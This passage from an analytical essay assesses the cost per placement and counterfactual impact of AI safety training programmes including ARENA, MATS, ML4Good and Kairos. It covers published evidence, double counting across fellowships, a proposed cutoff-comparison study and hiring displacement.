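In the 5.0 report, ARENA explains that most of the eight came because the course would help them do jobs they had already accepted. For 6.0, ARENA counts offers to continue existing safety work along with new ones. In the 8.0 report, ARENA states that all six offers predated the course. It also describes two other people, whose hiring processes began through ARENA or its office, as "counterfactual placements", although neither had an offer yet. None of the five reports follows participants beyond the end of the course, so ARENA's real placement rate is unknown.

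The cost of a place seems to have risen. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program 2025* records a grant of £817,200 without saying which programs it covers. ARENA places 7.0 in its "2025 grant period", so the grant may have paid for 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0. Those three programs had 84 participants, so the grant would come to £9,700 each, about 30% more than in 2024. ARENA spent more on accommodation in this period after complaints about the housing for 4.0, and the grant may also have covered work on the curriculum.

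ARENA has defended its value for money without giving a cost. One commenter on the 4.0 report complained that it omitted funding, and doubted that a five-week course with all expenses paid was a cheap way to discover that AI safety isn't for you, compared with a weekend hackathon. ARENA replied that its course was among the most cost-effective in technical AI safety, citing its selectivity, the absence of stipends, the four participants who got jobs immediately and the 24 who were looking for one. It added that hackathons serve a different purpose, giving people a first taste of the field rather than weeks of training.

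Participants in ARENA 4.0 guessed that learning the material alone would have taken them 10.2 weeks, even with access to ARENA's exercises. By that estimate, the course saved each of them about five weeks, at a cost of roughly £1,400 per week saved. This holds only if they would have finished on their own, which is doubtful. One participant in 8.0 thought speed mattered less than having "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

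ARENA 4.0 would match the most favourable MATS figure, $45,000 per placement, if about seven of its 33 participants ended up in the field, and would match $69,000 if five did. It has a good chance of beating both, since four participants had jobs on the last day and 24 more were looking. But for alumni who go on to MATS or LASR Labs before finding a job, ARENA's £7,450 per participant is only part of the cost of their training.

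## Whether participants would have entered the field anyway

At $45,000 per placement, the most favourable MATS figure, each additional researcher costs $90,000 if half of the people placed would have entered the field anyway and $180,000 if three quarters would have. If only 16% needed the program, as BlueDot Impact's figures imply for its 2022 course, the cost is about $280,000. No program has published evidence that would show which of these estimates is closest to the truth.

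### What the programs publish

In 2026, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited what 17 training programs, including MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp, had published about their results. The specialist used AI to find the figures, then checked each one against the program's own page.

| Evidence | Programs publishing it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, or any follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
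| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort started | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |

Every program that discussed its counterfactual impact had only asked participants about it. Some of the highest figures also came with the least detail. LASR Labs published its figure, 90% of alumni working in AI safety or security, only in recruitment posts. The Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for policy work, published its 70% (58 of 83) only in an appeal for donations.

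AI Safety Camp, one of the poorest of the 17 programs, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Kidd thought this was a selection effect, because the camp was struggling to raise money and better-funded programs had little reason to pay for an assessment. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. The main funder may therefore know more than the public does about whether participants would have entered the field anyway, but nobody outside can check its reasoning.

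The audit prompted one publication, an impact assessment that ML4Good had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good runs eight-day AI safety bootcamps in several countries. According to ML4Good, the assessment includes a full cost per outcome, the survey's response rate and an attempt to extrapolate to people who didn't reply. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before running the bootcamps. It has no comparison group yet but hopes to include one for its next cohort. Without one, any adjustment for people who would have entered the field anyway has to rely on participants' own answers or ML4Good's judgment.

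Carolina Oliveira, then at ML4Good, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that its average bootcamp cost about €30,000 and took about 20 people, which works out at about €1,500 each. She said teaching staff were the largest expense, followed by the venue. It isn't clear whether the €30,000 includes any of the pay of ML4Good's two full-time employees. At €1,500 a place, each additional researcher would cost €15,000 if one participant in ten entered the field because of the bootcamp, and €75,000 if one in fifty did.

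Kairos, which supports university groups and runs the remote research program SPAR, reported that about 80 people had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programs (Kairos, 2026). It also announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for the next two years. Kairos made those 80 placements on earlier budgets, and it had only three staff as late as January 2026, so dividing the new funding by the placements, which gives $625,000 each, doesn't measure what they cost. The new money will pay for future work, some of which isn't training, such as an incubator for new organisations and a shared database of job candidates.

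Calculating the cost of the 80 people requires knowing what Kairos had already spent on the programs they attended. The cost per placement for the $50 million can't be calculated until its results are known. If the money were meant only to fund placements, it would need to produce about 1,100 of them to match $45,000 each.

The 80 placements may also include people who would have entered the field anyway. Kairos had an AI agent search for past participants in full-time AI safety jobs, and staff checked each match. It calls the count conservative and believes that a large fraction of the jobs are mostly due to its work, partly because many of these people had attended no other organisation's programs. That is some evidence that its programs made a difference, but people can also find a job in the field by reading about it and applying, without attending any program.

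### What participants say

Asking alumni whether they needed a program is easy, and MATS has done it more than most programs have. In MATS's 2024 survey, the 78% who thought the program might have been necessary were answering about a publication, not their careers. The survey's questions about jobs are closer to what a funder wants to know. About half of the respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round, and only 8% of these said MATS had contributed nothing to their progress. But a program can help nearly everyone get a job even if few of them needed it to get one.

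A few alumni addressed the counterfactual directly. One wrote that without MATS "I likely wouldn't have gone into technical research", but wasn't sure the change was for the better. Another said the program made them feel out of place in the AI safety community and slowed their involvement. MATS may therefore have discouraged a few people as well as bringing some in, and a count of successful alumni leaves out those who were discouraged.

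The same survey found that 30% of alumni would have come without a stipend. The auditor considered this possibly the most significant finding in the report, because people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are probably the most likely to have found another way into the field. That is plausible, but they could also have been willing because they had no comparable alternative. If exactly that 30% would have entered the field anyway, the cost would rise from $45,000 per placement to about $64,000 per added researcher. There is no reason to think the split is that neat, since many people who needed the stipend might also have entered the field another way.

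Kidd argues that strong applicants who could get a job at a leading AI safety organisation would take it over a place at MATS. This is a reasonable argument that most fellows couldn't have had such a job when they started the program, but we can infer little from it about where they would have been a year later.

Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team describes two surveys, in 2020 and 2023, of people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The respondents included staff at AI companies and policy organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. In 2023, 60% of the 329 respondents named at least one program or organisation that the team was funding.

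| Influence named in the top four | Respondents, out of 329 |
|---|---|
| A university group | 82 (25%) |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit | 66 (20%) |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 (12%) |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 (11%) |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps | 7 (2%) |
| MATS, then called SERI MATS | 6 (2%) |
| The online AGI Safety Fundamentals course | 5 (2%) |

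This is decent evidence that organised efforts change careers, which is how Bergal uses it. It can't show what share of any one program's participants would have entered the field anyway, because the team surveyed people who had already succeeded or looked likely to, and an important influence may not have been necessary. The team was also evaluating its own grants.

The low count for MATS isn't a good measure of the program either, because it was less than two years old in 2023 and had trained far fewer people than university groups had reached. Still, the ranking fits a pattern in which people first become interested through a student group, a website or a book and look for training afterwards. If that is typical, much of what draws people into the field happens before they apply to a fellowship.

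A placement count can miss much of a program's value when a participant was already working in the field, as Marius Hobbhahn's career shows. According to Bergal, he did a master's and began a PhD in machine learning to prepare for AI safety work, and was already doing some of that work on an LTFF grant in 2022. He then attended MATS in early 2023 and founded Apollo Research, which he says would not exist without the program. MATS can't count him as an added researcher, but if he is right about Apollo, supporting him may be one of the most valuable things the program has done.

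### When several programs train the same person

People who move from one program to the next get counted more than once. Christopher Clay reviewed the profiles of 647 alumni and current participants of nine fellowships, including MATS, for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. If every program counted its own alumni, these 647 people would appear at least 786 times (Clay does not calculate this total). The real overlap is probably larger, because Clay relied on LinkedIn, where people often leave out less prestigious programs.

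Of the 218 people from MATS, 33 had done another fellowship beforehand and 15 did one afterwards. Clay found 13 links between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. He also estimated that about 80% of all the alumni still worked in AI safety, but he judged this quickly by eye, without a formal definition, and cautions that it is only a rough indication.

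Dividing the credit between programs is harder than removing duplicates. Suppose someone attends ARENA at a cost of $9,600 and then MATS at a cost of $53,600, and would have dropped out of the field if they had missed either one. Each program can truthfully claim to have added a researcher, so a funder who adds up their reports would count two researchers for $63,200 when there is only one. If instead either program would have been enough by itself, neither made a difference given that the other existed. Both should then claim nothing, even though the person would not be in the field if both had closed.

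Giving each program half the credit makes the total correct in both cases, but it doesn't show a funder what would happen if one of them shut down. Kidd objected to comparing AI Safety Camp with research grants for the same underlying reason, since a new researcher needs both training and funding for the work that follows.

### Comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff

The auditor proposed comparing the later careers of applicants who narrowly got in with those of applicants who narrowly missed, instead of relying on participants' guesses. The two groups should be similar, so a difference in their careers is probably due to the program. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design, because it looks for a jump in outcomes at the cutoff score. Most of these programs are suited to it because they score their applicants, reject a large majority and keep everyone's contact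 details.

A program takes the scores from a past round, finds the applicants near the cutoff and looks up who is working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. LinkedIn is enough for most of these lookups, with publications as a secondary measure. The program would need applicants' consent or a documented legal basis for using their data this way. The auditor also recommended registering the analysis in advance and having someone record the outcomes without knowing who had been admitted.

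The result would fit directly into the cost formula. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of those just above the cutoff are in the field, compared with 40% of those just below. The difference of 20 percentage points is *P* × *A* for people near the cutoff. At Kidd's marginal cost of $40,800 a place, each placement would then cost $68,000 and each added researcher $204,000.

The method depends on selection being fairly noisy near the cutoff, which it probably is. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with job performance. In *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's own data, application data explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A coding test that helped predict who got in barely predicted how well they did. But only admitted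 applicants have ratings, so the data can't show how well MATS distinguishes strong applicants from weak ones across the whole pool.

Small cohorts are the most serious practical problem. ARENA takes about 30 people at a time and LASR Labs fewer than 20, so the auditor suggested pooling data across programs, or at least comparing admitted applicants with near-misses without the full statistical method. MATS may be large enough for the simpler version. For summer 2026 it made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second ended up in the field, a standard test would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 30 people in each group, as at ARENA, the chance would be about 40%. (Neither calculation is in the audit.)

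Kidd mainly objected to a different proposal, a commenter's suggestion that MATS randomly choose among its best applicants for one round. He replied that mentors pick the fellows, volunteer their time and won't work with people they don't want. He also thinks AI may match human abilities within a few years, so he is reluctant to weaken even one cohort. The auditor answered that a study of past applicants would not require randomisation or force mentors to take anyone. The mentors' role does complicate the analysis, because each research group ranks its own applicants and there is no single cutoff. An analyst would have to measure how close each applicant came to being accepted by the groups they applied to.

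Kidd was also concerned about time, since the most important results of MATS tend to appear 6 to 18 months after the program. Most of that wait is already over for earlier cohorts. The auditor pointed out that the time it takes to get a first job in the field is observable for both groups, so a study could measure whether the program gets people into the field sooner, as well as whether it gets more people to enter.

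Someone who works with ML4Good objected that a bootcamp for 15 people exists mostly for the best three, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that studying people near the cutoff would reveal nothing about those three. When another commenter made a similar point, the auditor replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so the program may make the most difference to applicants near the cutoff. That is a fair guess about who enters the field, but it doesn't cover someone like Hobbhahn, who was already in it and founded an organisation. The auditor accepted that the study design can help a funder choose between funding 60 and 70 places, but is less suited to deciding whether a program should exist.

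Some applicants who narrowly miss a place at MATS will get in at the next attempt or join another fellowship. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) counts 569 people, about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants, who had applied before. Comparing near-misses with accepted applicants would then show how much a place at MATS adds beyond a person's other options, including other training, and could make training as a whole look less useful than it is.

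### Whether someone else would have filled the job

Even a perfect comparison of applicants would not account for the people they compete with for jobs. If a fellowship gets someone hired who would never otherwise have worked in AI safety, but the employer would have hired an equally good candidate instead, the fellowship has not added to the work being done. Economists call this displacement. At $90,000 per added researcher, each net addition to the workforce costs $180,000 if equally good candidates would have filled half of the jobs, assuming those candidates leave the field when they miss out.

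Displacement is most likely where each job has many qualified candidates, which may increasingly be the case in junior research. An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about hiring needs, and found that organisations lacked senior researchers to supervise the juniors already available. Even with money to hire more people, each senior researcher can mentor only so many before quality suffers. Organisations therefore look for recruits who need little supervision. Several also expect AI to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years.

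Displacement may be low even when supervisors are scarce. If an employer would leave a post empty rather than hire someone who needs close supervision, a program graduate who can work independently can take the post without displacing anyone. Displacement also matters less for alumni who start organisations, because they create jobs instead of competing for them.

Programs can help employers even when the participants would have entered the field anyway. Teichman's interviewees trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or a reference from a researcher they knew, more than credentials or publications. A fellowship provides months of such evidence. Some organisations wanted four-week trials that would screen four or five times as many people, even though less research would get done. Alumni seem to value this evidence too. In the 2025 survey behind *Where do MATS alumni go?*, 30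 respondents said MATS had strengthened their résumé and 21 credited it with a mentor's reference, compared with 32 who said it had improved their skills.

A better résumé may help one good candidate beat another, which is displacement, but it can also help an employer find the right person sooner. The auditor agreed that screening is a real service and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person themselves. Hiring managers could also say who else was in the final round and what they would have done if the person they hired had never applied. None of the 17 programs has published answers to any of these questions.
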